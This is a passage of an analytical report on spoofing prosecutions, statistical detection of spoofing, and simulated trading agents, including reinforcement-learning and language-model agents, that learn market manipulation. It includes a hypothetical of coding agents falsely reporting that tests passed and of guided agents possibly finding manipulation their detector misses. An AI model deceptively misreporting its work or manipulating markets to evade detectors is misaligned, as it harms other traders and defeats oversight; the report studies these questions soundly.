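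The defence used statistics as well. One of its experts testified that Chan had cancelled large orders at twice Flotron's rate, and that Flotron was much better at getting large orders filled. The prosecutor Avi Perry dismissed this comparison, saying, "Those are the days you walk into a bank and don't rob it." Perry was right that honest trading on other days does not excuse spoofing. But the honest days matter when investigators have searched a long record for suspicious sequences, because a busy trader might produce some of those by chance.

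The jury acquitted Flotron after a few hours. Jurors may have thought that he hadn't spoofed, that he had spoofed without meaning to defraud anyone, or that he had spoofed to defraud others but had no partner. Histed and colleagues doubt that the government can win a trial on statistics and trading patterns alone. They may be right, but this verdict doesn't settle the question, because prosecutors had other evidence and needed to prove an agreement that order data could hardly show.

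### Thakkar and the software he wrote

Jitesh Thakkar, who ran a small Illinois software company called Edge Financial Technologies, did not place any of the orders in his case. In 2011 Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, asked him for a program to trade S&P 500 futures. Sarao later pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing. His trading may have contributed to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when US share prices plunged within minutes. A judge sentenced Sarao to a year of home detention after his "extraordinary cooperation" with the government, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

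The dispute was about a function called Back-of-Book, which the CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2018) describes in detail. In this market, the exchange filled orders at the same price in the order in which they had arrived. A trader who made an order larger lost their place and went to the back of the queue. The function used that rule to keep a large order visible but unlikely to trade:

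1. Sarao placed a large order, often for about 300 contracts.
2. When other traders added enough contracts at the same price, the software reduced his order by one contract and then raised it by one. This sent the whole order to the back of the queue.
3. If somebody still managed to fill any part of the order, the software cancelled the rest at once.

The last step closely resembles Coscia's rule about partial fills, and the documents also looked incriminating. In the agreement he prepared, Thakkar noted that Sarao "doesn't want to be hit on the join orders", a type of order that could use the function. The complaint also quotes Sarao telling Thakkar that constant changes of one contract "started to look a little strange", so the function should react only to larger orders from other traders.

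Prosecutors charged Thakkar with conspiracy and with aiding and abetting spoofing. Perkins Coie's *Bellwether Spoofing Case Goes to Trial in Chicago* (2019) reports that their main witness, Sarao, was confident Thakkar knew enough about trading to realise what the program was for. But Sarao also conceded that the two had never agreed to "spoof the market", and that he alone decided when to place and cancel orders and whether to switch the function on. FinanceFeeds' *Software developer accused of spoofing secures partial acquittal* (2019) notes that he was testifying under a plea deal in the hope of a shorter sentence. That gave him a reason to help the prosecution, which makes his denial of any agreement easier to believe. The judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy before the case reached the jury.

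The remaining question was whether Thakkar had known how Sarao would use the software. His lawyers said it had lawful uses, such as creating fill-and-kill orders on exchanges that did not offer them. They compared him to someone who sells a phone that a customer later uses in a drug deal, according to two lawyers writing for Bloomberg Law. The comparison is too favourable to him, since phone sellers do not build each phone to a customer's specification. But ten of the twelve jurors favoured acquittal, and the judge, who had already called it a "thin case", declared a mistrial. Prosecutors dropped the case two weeks later, as Perkins Coie's *DOJ Abandons "Secondary" Spoofing Case* (2019) records.

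Some of the evidence against Thakkar could support either side. He kept the right to resell the program, which the CFTC presented as an attempt to profit from a powerful tool. But a programmer who hopes to sell a product to other customers may believe that it is legal. The agency also pointed out that he had served on one of its advisory groups, which discussed spoofing. He joined in March 2012, four months after delivering the first version of the program, though he was still improving it. He received a flat $24,200 and no share of Sarao's profits, so he had little to gain from the spoofing itself.

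A tool's design is good evidence of what the tool does and what the person who ordered it wanted. It is weaker evidence about the builder, who may understand every function without knowing the customer's plan. Prosecutors accepted this in Park's case and never charged him. In Thakkar's case, they explained that Park had not known that Coscia intended any wrongdoing, which is a little surprising because Park had heard the word "decoy".

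In August 2020, the CFTC agreed to drop its civil claims against Thakkar, while his company, Edge, agreed to pay $72,600 (Rosen, 2020, *CFTC agrees to dismiss Chicagoland software developer Jitesh Thakkar*). The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois found in its *Consent Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2020) that Edge had known Sarao planned to spoof. Edge neither admitted nor denied the finding, which was never tested at trial.

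### How the cases compare

| Defendant | Order data | Designs, messages or admissions | Insiders who testified | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coscia | Ten weeks of his trading | Cancellation rules in his software | The programmer he hired | Convicted of spoofing and fraud |
| Smith and Nowak | 100 episodes, plus their broader trading | Chats matched to orders | Three former colleagues | Convicted of spoofing, fraud and attempted manipulation; acquitted of conspiracy |
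| Jordan | Not in dispute, since he conceded that he spoofed | Admission to the FBI | None needed to prove that he spoofed | Convicted of wire fraud |
| Flotron | Several hundred examples, which defence experts disputed | Chats and emails | Two former colleagues | Acquitted of conspiracy, the only charge left |
| Thakkar | More than 1,000 of Sarao's orders | Emails, a contract and the Back-of-Book function | Sarao, who denied any agreement | Acquitted of conspiracy; jury split on the rest, and prosecutors dropped it |

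The prosecution of Flotron had every kind of evidence in the table and still failed, so having more kinds of evidence does not guarantee a conviction. What prosecutors had to prove is a better predictor here. The four convicted men had placed the orders themselves, and juries convicted them for their own intent. Charges that depended on an agreement or on knowledge of somebody else's plan did badly. The jury that convicted Smith and Nowak acquitted them of conspiracy. Bloomberg News' *JPMorgan Precious-Metals Traders Found Guilty in Spoofing Trial* reported that it also cleared Jeffrey Ruffo, a salesman on their desk. Five prosecutions are too few to establish a rule, but the difference makes sense, because an order is more direct evidence of what its owner wanted than of what a colleague or supplier knew.

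### What counts as a program design for an AI agent

Coscia's rules showed both what he wanted and what his software would do, because the software followed them. Developers of an AI agent that runs on a learned policy also leave records of what they wanted, but the agent may do something else. There are four main places to look for evidence of intent.

**Instructions** are the simplest evidence. A developer who tells an agent to make demand look strong before it sells has asked for something close to a "decoy", but one who tells it to get the best price has not, even if the agent then spoofs.

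**Reward** is the score that training pushes an agent to increase. If the score is trading profit and cancelling orders costs nothing, an agent may learn to spoof because spoofing is profitable. But every trading firm wants profit, so this reward is very weak evidence of the developer's intent. A bonus for pushing the price towards the agent's small orders would be much harder to explain innocently.

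**Training data** can contain misconduct that nobody noticed. An agent that learns by imitating human traders might copy a spoofer in the data. An investigator would want to know whether the developers chose that trader's records, and what they knew about how the trader made money.

**Deployment settings** include the hand-written limits and controls around a model. If hand-written code cancels every large order after a partial fill, a court could interpret it much as the court in Coscia's case interpreted his program's rules. An investigator should therefore establish whether a cancellation came from such code or from the model's learned policy.

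These records can be misleading about the agent. Developers might forbid spoofing and still train an agent that does it. The instruction would count in the developers' favour, but it wouldn't explain the agent's orders. Developers might also ask for an agent that places decoy orders and get one that never learns to. The request would be evidence against the developers, but the agent's large orders could be sincere.

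Developers can also run the agent many times before a customer uses it, an opportunity Thakkar largely lacked. Test results, and the messages in which staff discussed them, may therefore be better evidence of human intent than the original design. If staff saw the agent placing and cancelling decoy orders and released it anyway, saying that nobody had asked for that behaviour would be a weak defence. It would still be unclear what the agent was doing when it placed the orders. On that question, the closest counterpart to the traders' chats is the agent's reasoning trace, the text a language model writes while working towards an answer or action.

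## Lawful trading that looks like spoofing

Coscia objected that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders. The Seventh Circuit did not dispute the figure, but replied that his own conduct fell so clearly within the ban that he could not challenge the law on behalf of a hypothetical honest trader. That settled the argument in his case, but an investigator searching a whole market still needs to know how often honest traders leave the same records.

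### Why honest traders cancel so much

Most orders in these markets go unfilled, as Thomson Reuters' *Spoofing* (2019), a guide for lawyers, points out. Market makers help explain why. A market maker offers to buy and sell at the same time and earns the difference between the two prices. Suppose one bids for 50 contracts at $99 and offers 50 at $101. If news raises the value to $102, a faster trader can buy at $101 and profit at the market maker's expense, so the market maker cancels both quotes and enters higher ones. This can happen many times a minute.

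Suppose somebody buys the 50 contracts on offer. The market maker may take this as a sign that the price is rising, and immediately cancel the $99 bid to place a higher one. In the log, a sell order fills and a buy order is cancelled a moment later, which is also how a spoof ends.

Hedging across exchanges produces cancellations that look even stranger. A trader might bid for oil futures in New York, planning to sell a nearly identical contract in London as soon as the bid fills. If the London price drops, the plan would lose money, so the trader withdraws the bid. Somebody who has only the New York data sees a sudden cancellation with no apparent cause.

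A trader with 1,000 contracts to sell may spread them over several prices and cancel the rest when the market turns. This resembles layering, a form of spoofing that uses several decoy orders at different prices. But a trader can't easily keep orders close to the best price from being filled. The consultancy CRA's *Layered Orders* (2022) examined sudden moves in which orders at two or more prices trade within the same millisecond. In its gold futures sample, these moves happened about once every 12 seconds and accounted for 17% of trades. A trader who leaves large orders at the two best prices therefore needs to be willing to trade them.

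| Lawful practice | What it shares with spoofing | What usually differs |
|---|---|---|
| Updating a market maker's quotes | Very high cancellation rate, short-lived orders, some cancellations just after a fill on the other side | Similar sizes on both sides, and both sides trade over time |
| Hedging across exchanges | Fast cancellations with no visible cause | No order on the other side of the same order book benefits |
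| Splitting a large order | Several visible orders on one side, which the trader withdraws together | A good part of the total trades |
| Iceberg orders | Spoofers often use one as the genuine order | They hide size, so they cannot exaggerate supply or demand |
| Stop-loss orders, which take effect only at a set price | Many never trade | Other traders usually cannot see them before the price gets there |
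| Fill-or-kill orders, which trade in full at once or not at all | Extremely short life and possibly a low fill ratio | They never wait in the order book, so they display nothing |

The differences in the last column are harder to see when a trader runs several strategies at once. A bank's trading desk, for example, may make markets, hedge for clients and sell a large holding on the same afternoon. Leonard, Haas and Pegden (2024) warn in *Order and trade data analysis in recent spoofing investigations* that overlapping strategies on both sides of a market can produce a spoofing pattern by coincidence. Sometimes a large order from one strategy sits opposite a small order from another, and the small one fills first.

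### Cancelling on a condition

In Coscia's case, the Seventh Circuit distinguished spoofing from lawful trading by the trader's plan. Lawful traders cancel an order because of something that happens after they place it, while spoofers never want the order to trade. The law firm Davis Polk, in its note *Spoofing Rule Governing Commodities Trading Survives Constitutional Vagueness Challenge*, took this as some guidance but still saw "significant uncertainty" about where courts would draw the line. In Coscia's view, quoted in Bates White's *An Update On Spoofing And Its Challenges*, the decision left the markets "utterly unclear as to what trading activity is permissible".

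He had a point, because spoofers also cancel orders when certain conditions are met, as his own software did. Smith and Nowak relied on this when they argued that the evidence showed at most an intent to cancel *if* their genuine orders filled.

The Seventh Circuit was a little impatient with the argument. The trial judge had already told jurors that spoofing required an unconditional purpose to cancel the entire order, and they still convicted. The appeal judges added that the word "unconditional" was redundant, because a trader who places an order while willing to trade under some condition lacks the intent to cancel that the ban requires.

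The court's reasoning is sound, but it is easier to apply after asking what the trader would do in each possible outcome. Suppose two traders each bid for 10 contracts and offer to sell 500. The honest one will accept whichever trade comes first and cancel the other order. The spoofer wants only to buy the 10. If the small bid fills first, both cancel the large offer and their records are identical. But if somebody starts buying the 500, the honest trader lets the sale continue, while the spoofer hurries to cancel the rest of the offer.

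Trading data can therefore reveal the difference between spoofing and lawful trading, but only when the large order begins to trade, which a competent spoofer rarely lets happen. An investigator needs to find those occasions and see what the trader did next, which a fill ratio near zero does not show.

The court's reasoning also seems to protect some traders whose orders mislead people. A trader who wants 100 contracts might bid for 100 on each of three exchanges, knowing from the start that they will cancel at least two of the bids. They would be happy for any one of the three to fill, so under that reasoning none of the bids is a spoof, even though together they make the trader's demand look three times its real size.

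### The explanations that Mizuho's traders gave

A British case shows how a tribunal can test in detail a trader's claim to have followed a lawful strategy. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial markets regulator, accused Diego Urra, Jorge Lopez Gonzalez and Poojan Sheth of misleading other traders in futures on Italian government bonds. All three worked for the London arm of Mizuho, a Japanese bank. The Upper Tribunal's *Jorge Lopez Gonzalez & Ors v The Financial Conduct Authority* (2025) covers 341 large orders in 233 episodes from June and July 2016. The tribunal found that all three had deliberately committed market abuse.

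According to the FCA, the Mizuho traders cancelled 98.5% of their large orders before any part had traded. That is almost exactly the rate that Coscia attributed to high-frequency traders in general, so it means little without a comparison. The FCA found that other participants who placed orders of at least 200 contracts cancelled only 27.72% of them untouched. These participants are a better comparison group than "other traders", but they priced their orders differently. They placed 80.34% of their large orders at the best available price or better, while the Mizuho traders placed only 1.93% at the best price. That difference must explain some of the gap in fills.

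The traders had reasons for staying away from the best price. Urra and Sheth said they were looking for information. A client with a big bond trade might split it among several dealers so that none saw the whole. Urra and Sheth hoped that showing a large futures order slightly away from the market would attract a dealer who urgently needed to hedge such a trade. If nobody came, they would learn that there was probably no hidden trade. Lopez said he was trying to hedge client orders before they arrived.

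Both strategies would produce large, visible orders that rarely trade, so the low fill ratio could do little to distinguish them from spoofing. The tribunal had to check whether the traders' other behaviour fit the strategies. Clifford Chance's *Upper Tribunal decision in Urra, Lopez & Sheth v FCA* (2025) sets out its reasons. A trader testing the market should leave an order up long enough to learn something, but these orders lasted only seconds and disappeared just after the small order filled. Nobody had written down the strategy or anything learned from it. None of Lopez's 88 supposed hedges traded, and he often placed them late in the day, when he could expect few new client requests.

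The traders' best evidence was 34 large orders with no small order opposite them. A spoof order is meant to help a genuine order, so these orders fitted the traders' account better than the FCA's. Their lawyers accused the regulator of the "Texas sharpshooter" fallacy, in which a man fires at a barn and then paints a target around the bullet holes. The tribunal accepted that the 34 orders were consistent with the claimed strategies but thought that other evidence heavily outweighed this. Only 3 of Lopez's 88 orders were of this kind.

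The sharpshooter objection has some force. The FCA used several signs of spoofing to pick out the 233 episodes, including an overlap with a small order, so it is no surprise that every large order in them overlapped with one. The 34 lone orders matter because they lie outside that selection. Their small number is more incriminating the less of the day the desk had a small order open. If it nearly always had one open, overlaps would happen by chance. The timing of the cancellations is harder to explain that way. Leonard and colleagues had raised a related worry before the hearing. They noted that the FCA's 2022 decision against Urra described "a sample of 10 occasions" without explaining how it chose them.

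### What an alarm is worth

At Mizuho, investigators examined three people they already suspected. A surveillance system monitors everyone, and most of those people are honest. In a hypothetical set of 1,000,000 order sequences, 100 are spoofs, and a detector catches 90% of the spoofs and wrongly flags 1% of the other sequences.

- Spoofs flagged: 90% of 100 = 90
- Lawful sequences flagged: 1% of 999,900 = 9,999
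- Share of alarms that are right: 90 ÷ (90 + 9,999) = 0.9%

More than 99% of the alarms are false, even though the detector rarely misclassifies a sequence. The detector is still useful because an alarm raises the chance that a sequence is a spoof from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 112.

The likelihood ratio measures how much evidence should change the odds. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the accusation is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the accusation is false. For this detector it is 90% ÷ 1%, or 90. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 9,999 by 90 gives 90 to 9,999, the same result as before.

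A second indicator with a likelihood ratio of 100 might appear in 80% of spoofs and 0.8% of lawful sequences. If it is independent of the first, it will appear in 72 of the 90 flagged spoofs and about 80 of the 9,999 false alarms. The probability of spoofing then rises from under 1% to 72 ÷ 152, or about 47%. This is still just short of the civil standard of proof, which is more likely than not.

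Independence requires that lawful sequences that the first detector wrongly flags are no more likely than other lawful sequences to show the second indicator, which is rarely true of trading data. If the first detector reacts to fast cancellations, its false alarms will mostly come from fast traders, who also have low fill ratios and high order-to-trade ratios. Suppose the second indicator appears in 20% of the false alarms instead of 0.8%. Requiring both indicators then leaves 72 spoofs and about 2,000 lawful sequences, so the probability that a remaining sequence is a spoof is only 3.5%.

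Evidence from a different source is more likely to be independent. An honest trader's quick cancellations don't make a colleague more likely to write that he is bidding up the price in order to sell, as a colleague did at JPMorgan. This is a good reason to look at messages and program designs, even when the trading pattern seems to be overwhelming evidence.

More alarms about the same person do not necessarily help either. A detector that wrongly flags one honest trade in a thousand would flag 300 in 300,000 honest trades, which is roughly the scale of the evidence against Flotron. The number of examples means little unless somebody compares it with the number an honest trader with the same business would have produced.

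### How well detectors do when researchers test them

Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *TradeGauntlet*, measured false alarms in a simulated market, where they knew what each trading program was for. They trained one detector on features such as the share of orders cancelled within a minute, and set it to flag at most 5% of the lawful sessions in its training data. In new sessions, it flagged a large market maker in 15 of 100 sessions and never flagged the four other lawful programs in a total of 400. The average false alarm rate was 3%, but the market maker's rate was 15%.

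A second, simpler detector, which counted orders and cancellations for each fill, flagged the large market maker in 22 sessions. The trained detector had also flagged 14 of those sessions, compared with about three expected if the two detectors were independent. An investigator who waited for both to agree would have cut the false alarms about this trader only from 15 to 14. Accepting an alarm from either one would have raised them to 23 without catching any more of the manipulative trading in the test, because the trained detector had already caught all of it. That perfect score is weak evidence of how it would perform in real markets, since its training data came from the same family of manipulative strategies as the test.

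Testing a detector is harder in a real market because nobody has a complete list of which orders were spoofs. Where researchers get their labels affects what a high score means.

One solution is to insert artificial spoofs into price data, as Cao and colleagues did for four stocks in earlier work described in *Learning Not to Spoof* (2023). The labels are certain, but the developers test the detector only against spoofs they thought of. Another solution is to label orders using thresholds. In *Protecting Retail Investors from Order Book Spoofing using a GRU-based Detection Model* (2021), one condition for calling an order manipulative is that the cancelled volume is large compared with the total volume waiting at the 25 best prices. A detector trained on such labels learns to reproduce the rule, and its accuracy measures how well it does so. *Detecting and Triaging Spoofing using Temporal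 Convolutional Networks* (2024) uses weak supervision, which trains a detector on rough labels instead of confirmed cases. It also notes that many unrelated updates to the order book can come between the steps of a spoof.

Labels from enforcement cases rest on an official accusation or finding. *Learning Not to Spoof* mentions detectors that used data from Chinese regulators, after publicised cases, to identify the days when spoofing had occurred. But regulators bring cases that they learn about through complaints or existing surveillance programs. A detector trained on those cases learns to find the spoofs that people already find, and every spoof that nobody noticed is labelled as lawful trading in its training data. The findings can also lack detail. Davis Polk observed that the CFTC's 2017 settlements with Citigroup and the Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi did not explain how the traders' strategies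 showed an unlawful intent to cancel.

Brogaard, Li and Yang (2023), in *Does High Frequency Market Manipulation Harm Market Quality?*, turned the patterns in court cases into six filters. They applied them to 127 Canadian stocks between May 2010 and July 2011, using data that identified each trader by a code. An order counted as potential spoofing if it met all of these conditions:

1. The trader eventually deleted it.
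2. Its price was better than the best existing price on its side of the market.
3. The trader placed it within a second after an order on the other side.
4. It was larger than that other order.
5. The trader cancelled it within a second after the other order filled or was itself cancelled.
6. The trader did not trade in the same direction during the second in which they placed it.

The filters found an average of 128 apparent spoofing attempts per stock per day, but the supposed genuine order filled in only about 5 of them. Some of the 128 may be lawful, because a market maker who posts a small offer, adds a larger bid at a better price and then withdraws both would meet every filter's criteria. Brogaard and colleagues acknowledge that spoofing is very hard to tell from market making, and say their strict criteria probably miss many spoofs.

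There is some evidence that the filters pick up misconduct. After US regulators announced manipulation cases, the flagged orders became less common in stocks that also traded in the United States, compared with stocks listed only in Canada. Traders who feared punishment seem to have changed their behaviour, but honest traders who feared a false accusation might have done the same. A change in the total also cannot show which individual orders were spoofs.

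The second filter would also have excluded almost all of the Mizuho traders' large orders, because the traders placed them behind the best price. A detector strict enough to miss a proven scheme can therefore still flag honest market makers.

### False alarms about AI agents

Nandi and colleagues also gave lawful trading tasks to two of Anthropic's language models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. In 1,680 simulated sessions, every alarm about the models' conduct occurred because a model's new order had traded against its own earlier one. None of the alarms matched a spoofing pattern. Sonnet traded with itself in 10 of 30 market-making sessions when it had no reminder about conduct and nothing blocked such orders, and in 2 of 30 with a one-sentence reminder. People sometimes trade with themselves to fake activity, but a model can also do it by entering a new quote without checking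 its old ones. The study did not try to estimate intent.

An alarm can therefore be right about what an agent did but wrong about why. In another invented example, a company's coding agents file a million reports, and 2,100 of them wrongly state that the software passed its tests. In 2,000 of these cases, the agent read an old log or thought that "run the tests" meant only some of them. In the other 100, it was deceiving the user. A checker that compares every report with the test log could flag all 2,100 false reports and no accurate ones, yet fewer than 5% of its alarms would involve deception.

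To separate the two groups, an investigator needs evidence that is more likely under deception than under error. One check is whether the mistakes go both ways. An agent that misreads logs should sometimes report a failure when the tests passed, while one that misreports results to look successful should not. But this check can fail when an ambiguous instruction caused the mistakes, because it may push them all in the same direction.

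Repetition is also weaker evidence against an AI agent than it was against the traders. Copies of a model share their training and often their instructions, so a single misunderstanding can appear in thousands of logs, which should not be counted as independent evidence. For the same reason, deception might be common in one model and absent in another, so a base rate from one would be a poor guide to the other.

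Alarms can still be worth investigating. In the spoofing example, checking all 10,089 alarms for an hour each would find 90 spoofs, or one for about every 112 hours of work. A regulator might well think that worthwhile. Punishing someone for each alarm would penalise 9,999 lawful sequences as well as the 90 spoofs. A mistaken inquiry does much less harm than a mistaken finding, so opening an inquiry can require much less evidence. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Notice in a nutshell*, a law firm's note on the Mizuho case, advises firms to consider alerts carefully and investigate where appropriate. It also warns traders not to treat a lack of alerts as proof that their conduct is lawful.

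For an AI agent, an inquiry might mean reading the full log, checking the instructions for ambiguity, or rerunning the task with one detail changed. In the meantime, a developer could restrict the agent's access without deciding that it had deceived anyone. A premature finding of deception could do harm, since retraining a model to be more honest will not fix an instruction that it misunderstood. The inquiry has to produce evidence that the detector did not already use, because listing the same fast cancellations that set off the alarm does not change the probability of spoofing.

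## Simulated traders that learn to spoof

A trading program can produce a spoofing pattern even if nobody asked it to deceive anyone. Since 2015, researchers have built simulated markets, given software traders the goal of making money, and watched for manipulation. Some of the resulting order records look suspicious even though no human planned to manipulate the market, so the results help in judging how much an order pattern can prove.

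Most of these studies use reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually favours the actions that have led to higher rewards. In a common version called Q-learning, the agent keeps an estimate of the total future reward from taking each action in each situation. Suppose a large bid earns nothing by itself, but the agent's next sale tends to fetch a better price. The estimate for placing the bid rises, and the agent does it more often, without needing any explanation of why the price went up.

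### Spoofing as a ready-made action

*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) models a trader who wants to buy more of two futures contracts while prices are rising. The trader moves around a small grid where each square is a portfolio. One square is blocked because too few people are trading one of the contracts. The trader can go around it with honest trades or use a "manipulative" action that moves the block out of the way.

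The trader loses one point for each trade, honest or manipulative, and earns one for reaching the target portfolio. From one square, manipulation reaches the target in two moves and honest trading takes four. The researchers calculated the best action in every square, and spoofing was among the best in most of them, often tied with an honest trade. When they raised the loss for manipulation to 4.53 points, to represent a fine, only honest trades remained optimal. Making manipulation unreliable worked less well, because spoofing was still worthwhile in some squares when it had only a 10% chance of shifting the block.

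The results were much the same for pinging, in which a fast trader places orders and cancels them almost instantly to find out whether a large hidden order is waiting. Pinging is lawful but controversial. In this version, the trader could not see the whole grid and had to act on clues about hidden orders. Pinging remained worthwhile when its effect was uncertain, but stopped being worthwhile when its cost rose to 4.91 points.

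Martínez-Miranda and colleagues gave the trader spoofing as a named action with a built-in effect on the market. They also say they chose this grid partly because manipulation might not be optimal in others. The study shows when a trader who already knows how to spoof would find it worthwhile, but not whether a program would come up with spoofing on its own.

### Learning to spoof, and learning not to

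In David Byrd's *Learning Not to Spoof*, the agent had no action called spoofing. Of the 1,010 other traders in the simulated market, 1,000 traded on private estimates of the stock's value. The other ten were fast traders who predicted the price from the balance of bids and offers in the order book, so a fake order could mislead them.

The agent could buy immediately, place a waiting bid slightly below the market, refresh or cancel that bid, sell, or do nothing. It observed a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether it held stock, whether it had open orders, and whether selling now would meet its profit target. Its reward was the profit or loss on each completed trade, minus a small charge for every message it sent to the exchange.

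To build a spoofing detector, Byrd first wrote a spoofing program by hand. The program bought stock, then used spoof bids to sell it at a higher price. Byrd trained the detector on sequences of 20 actions from this program and from the lawful traders. The detector's only inputs were whether each action was an order or a cancellation and whether it was on the buying or selling side. On about 520,000 new sequences, it raised 36 false alarms and missed one spoof. This nearly perfect result applies only to the one spoofing program that Byrd had written.

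Byrd then used the detector to discourage spoofing in two ways. The first reduced the reward by multiplying the profit from a successful trade by one minus the detector's score, so a $100 profit with a score of 0.9 would count as $10. The second changed how the agent chose its actions, without changing the reward. Before each choice, the software added each possible action to the agent's recent history, checked the detector's score, and made the suspicious actions less likely.

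| Agent | Detector's score (0 to 1) | Agent's daily profit | Average daily loss of the order-book traders, leaving out the fastest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could only buy, sell or wait | 0.000 | $405 | $1,776 |
| All actions, rewarded for profit | 0.755 | $61,764 | $756,587 |
| All actions, with the changed reward | 0.072 | $19,987 | $86,130 |
| All actions, with suspicious ones made less likely | 0.043 | $21,871 | $83,964 |

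The unrestricted agent discovered how to combine ordinary actions into a spoof, and earned more than a fixed spoofing policy that Byrd wrote for comparison ($48,627). Byrd had made the task easier by checking beforehand that spoofing would be profitable in this market and by fixing the size of the waiting bids, so the agent didn't have to discover that large orders work better.

The two guided agents made about a third as much profit as the unrestricted agent. It is less clear whether they had stopped spoofing. Byrd counts an agent as spoofing if the detector gives it a high score, and the guidance pushed these agents towards low scores from the same detector. The order-book traders still lost more than 45 times as much to them as to the agent that could only buy, sell or wait. The only extra actions available to the guided agents were placing, refreshing and cancelling waiting bids, so their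 extra profit must have come from those actions. They may have found a milder form of manipulation that the detector missed. Byrd acknowledges that the method can inhibit only behaviour that the detector recognises.

The agent's profit was also a poor measure of the damage. When the unrestricted agent was active, the ten order-book traders together lost about $7 million a day, and the agent collected less than 1% of it. Nearly all the rest went to the thousand traders who didn't read the order book.

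### When is a large order a spoof?

In *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2023) asked more generally under what conditions any algorithm that finds the most rewarding strategy would learn to spoof. They modelled a market maker who is penalised for holding too much stock. At each step, the market maker can place a small or large order at the best price, trade immediately, or do nothing.

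An order's chance of filling depends strongly on the balance between bids and offers in the order book. In Nasdaq data from April 2023, a bid for Cisco shares had an estimated 18.5% chance of filling within five seconds when offers heavily outweighed bids, but only 7.1% when bids heavily outweighed offers. Showing a large offer could therefore more than double the chance of buying. In all the stocks tested, an algorithm would learn to do this if the penalty for holding stock fell within a certain range.

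No single action in the model is a spoof, so the algorithm has to discover the sequence of actions that makes one. But the model supplies two important parts of that sequence. It automatically cancels each large order after one step, and in its main version the large order always shifts the balance of the order book.

Some of the learned behavior that the researchers call spoofing would not be spoofing under US law. They define a spoof as a large order followed by an order on the other side. In their Amazon example, this sequence was optimal only when the market maker preferred the large order to fill, because it could then quickly resell the stock. The law requires an intent to cancel the order before it fills, and a trader who hopes it will fill has no such intent.

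### Manipulation without spoof orders

*Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?* (Mizuta, 2020) tested whether a program would learn to move prices through real trades. It used a genetic algorithm, which generates many candidate strategies, keeps the most profitable, and recombines and randomly alters them. Each candidate was a list of 800 instructions, each to buy one share, sell one share or do nothing. The simulated market had 900 other traders, who gave different weights to the stock's underlying value, recent price trends and chance.

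After 15 million simulated runs, the winning list bought heavily at the start, which pushed the price up. Trend-following traders then kept buying, and the program sold to them at higher prices. Mizuta also ran the search on prices that did not react to the program's trades, as in backtesting, where developers test a strategy on historical data. In that search, the program simply bought a stock that was trading below its value.

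The manipulation that the program discovered wasn't spoofing, because the program could not place orders that waited in the book. Mizuta ran the whole search only once, and the other traders behaved identically in every run of the simulation unless the program's trades changed something. The result shows, as Mizuta intended, that a search for profit can find manipulation, but it doesn't show how easily.

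More recently, Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) claimed a similar discovery with reinforcement learning in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*. They replaced the other traders with an equation for how trades move the price. Small orders have a disproportionately large effect in this equation, since an order ten times as big moves the price only about 26% more. The agent had to finish with no stock, and after 500 practice runs it bought in each of the first 20 steps and sold everything in the last. This made a small but statistically significant profit when prices were moderately volatile, but when they were very volatile, the profit was too small to distinguish from chance.

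The reward formula weakens this as evidence that the agent discovered the strategy. As printed, the formula credits the agent at each step with the price times the quantity it buys, minus a trading cost. An agent that bought only to collect this reward, and then had to sell at the end, would trade the same way. Tsaknaki and colleagues note that the direction of trading fits the formula, and that the agent sold first when they reversed the sign.

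### Traders that use language models

In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025), a trading agent could also influence what another trader read. At each step, the agent chose a trade and a number from -1 to 1. The software turned the number into a phrase such as "extremely negative" and told a language model to write a social media post in that mood. The other trader bought or sold according to the mood of the posts it saw.

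The agent's reward was the change in the value of its portfolio. Its average daily profit was about $533 when it could not post and $803 when it could, a gain of 50%. The size of the gain is uncertain because the results varied a lot from day to day and Byrd tested the agent on the same hour of data used to train it. The agent was built with the ability to post, but it had to learn to slant its posts for profit. Byrd writes that the agent "did not know what its actions meant". The language model was given the mood to write in but no information about the trade the post was meant to help.

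Several studies from 2026 let language models make the trades. Nandi and colleagues gave two Claude models lawful tasks, and neither set off any spoofing alarms. They also asked one of the models, Claude Sonnet 5.5, to design order schedules that would profit from moving the price without breaking the simulator's conduct rules. It refused in all 240 rounds, describing the task as a request for a spoofing schedule. The researchers tried only one prompt, which stated the goal explicitly. A model that recognises spoofing in a written request might still miss it in a series of its own profitable orders.

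In *Your Agent Says Yes* (2026), AI agents promoted an asset and then sold it, but the researchers had built that pattern into the agents' roles. The models in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) traded against pricing errors and pushed prices towards fair value. The traders in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) are instructed only to maximise profit. However, each submits a single quantity per period and cannot place an order that waits, so they cannot spoof.

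None of these studies shows a language model discovering spoofing on its own. They also don't test training a language model on trading profit in a market where other traders read the order book, which would be the closest equivalent of Byrd's first experiment.

### The same pattern from a plan or from optimisation

A person who planned to make demand look strong and the unrestricted agent in *Learning Not to Spoof* could leave trading logs with the same order sizes, timing and fill ratios. Both logs would show large bids, quick cancellations and profitable sales. But the agent's policy consisted of profit estimates for combinations of yes-or-no facts, none of which was about what other traders believed. An investigator therefore could not tell from the trading pattern alone which log came from a plan to mislead.

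Mizuta's program is an even clearer case, because it was a fixed list of instructions that observed nothing while it traded, yet its trades looked like a scheme to draw in other buyers. More sophisticated systems can also seem to understand more than they do. In *Do LLMs Understand Limit Order Book Dynamics?* (2026), a language model trained on simulated order-book events generated almost perfectly valid sequences of orders, trades and cancellations without having learned the state of the book.

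A critic could reply that it doesn't matter what the policy represents, or whether the agent has any concept of a belief, because its behaviour depends on misleading other traders. Byrd's agent made its extra money because ten traders took its bids as a sign of demand. If they had ignored the bids, the bids would have earned nothing and training would not have favoured placing them.

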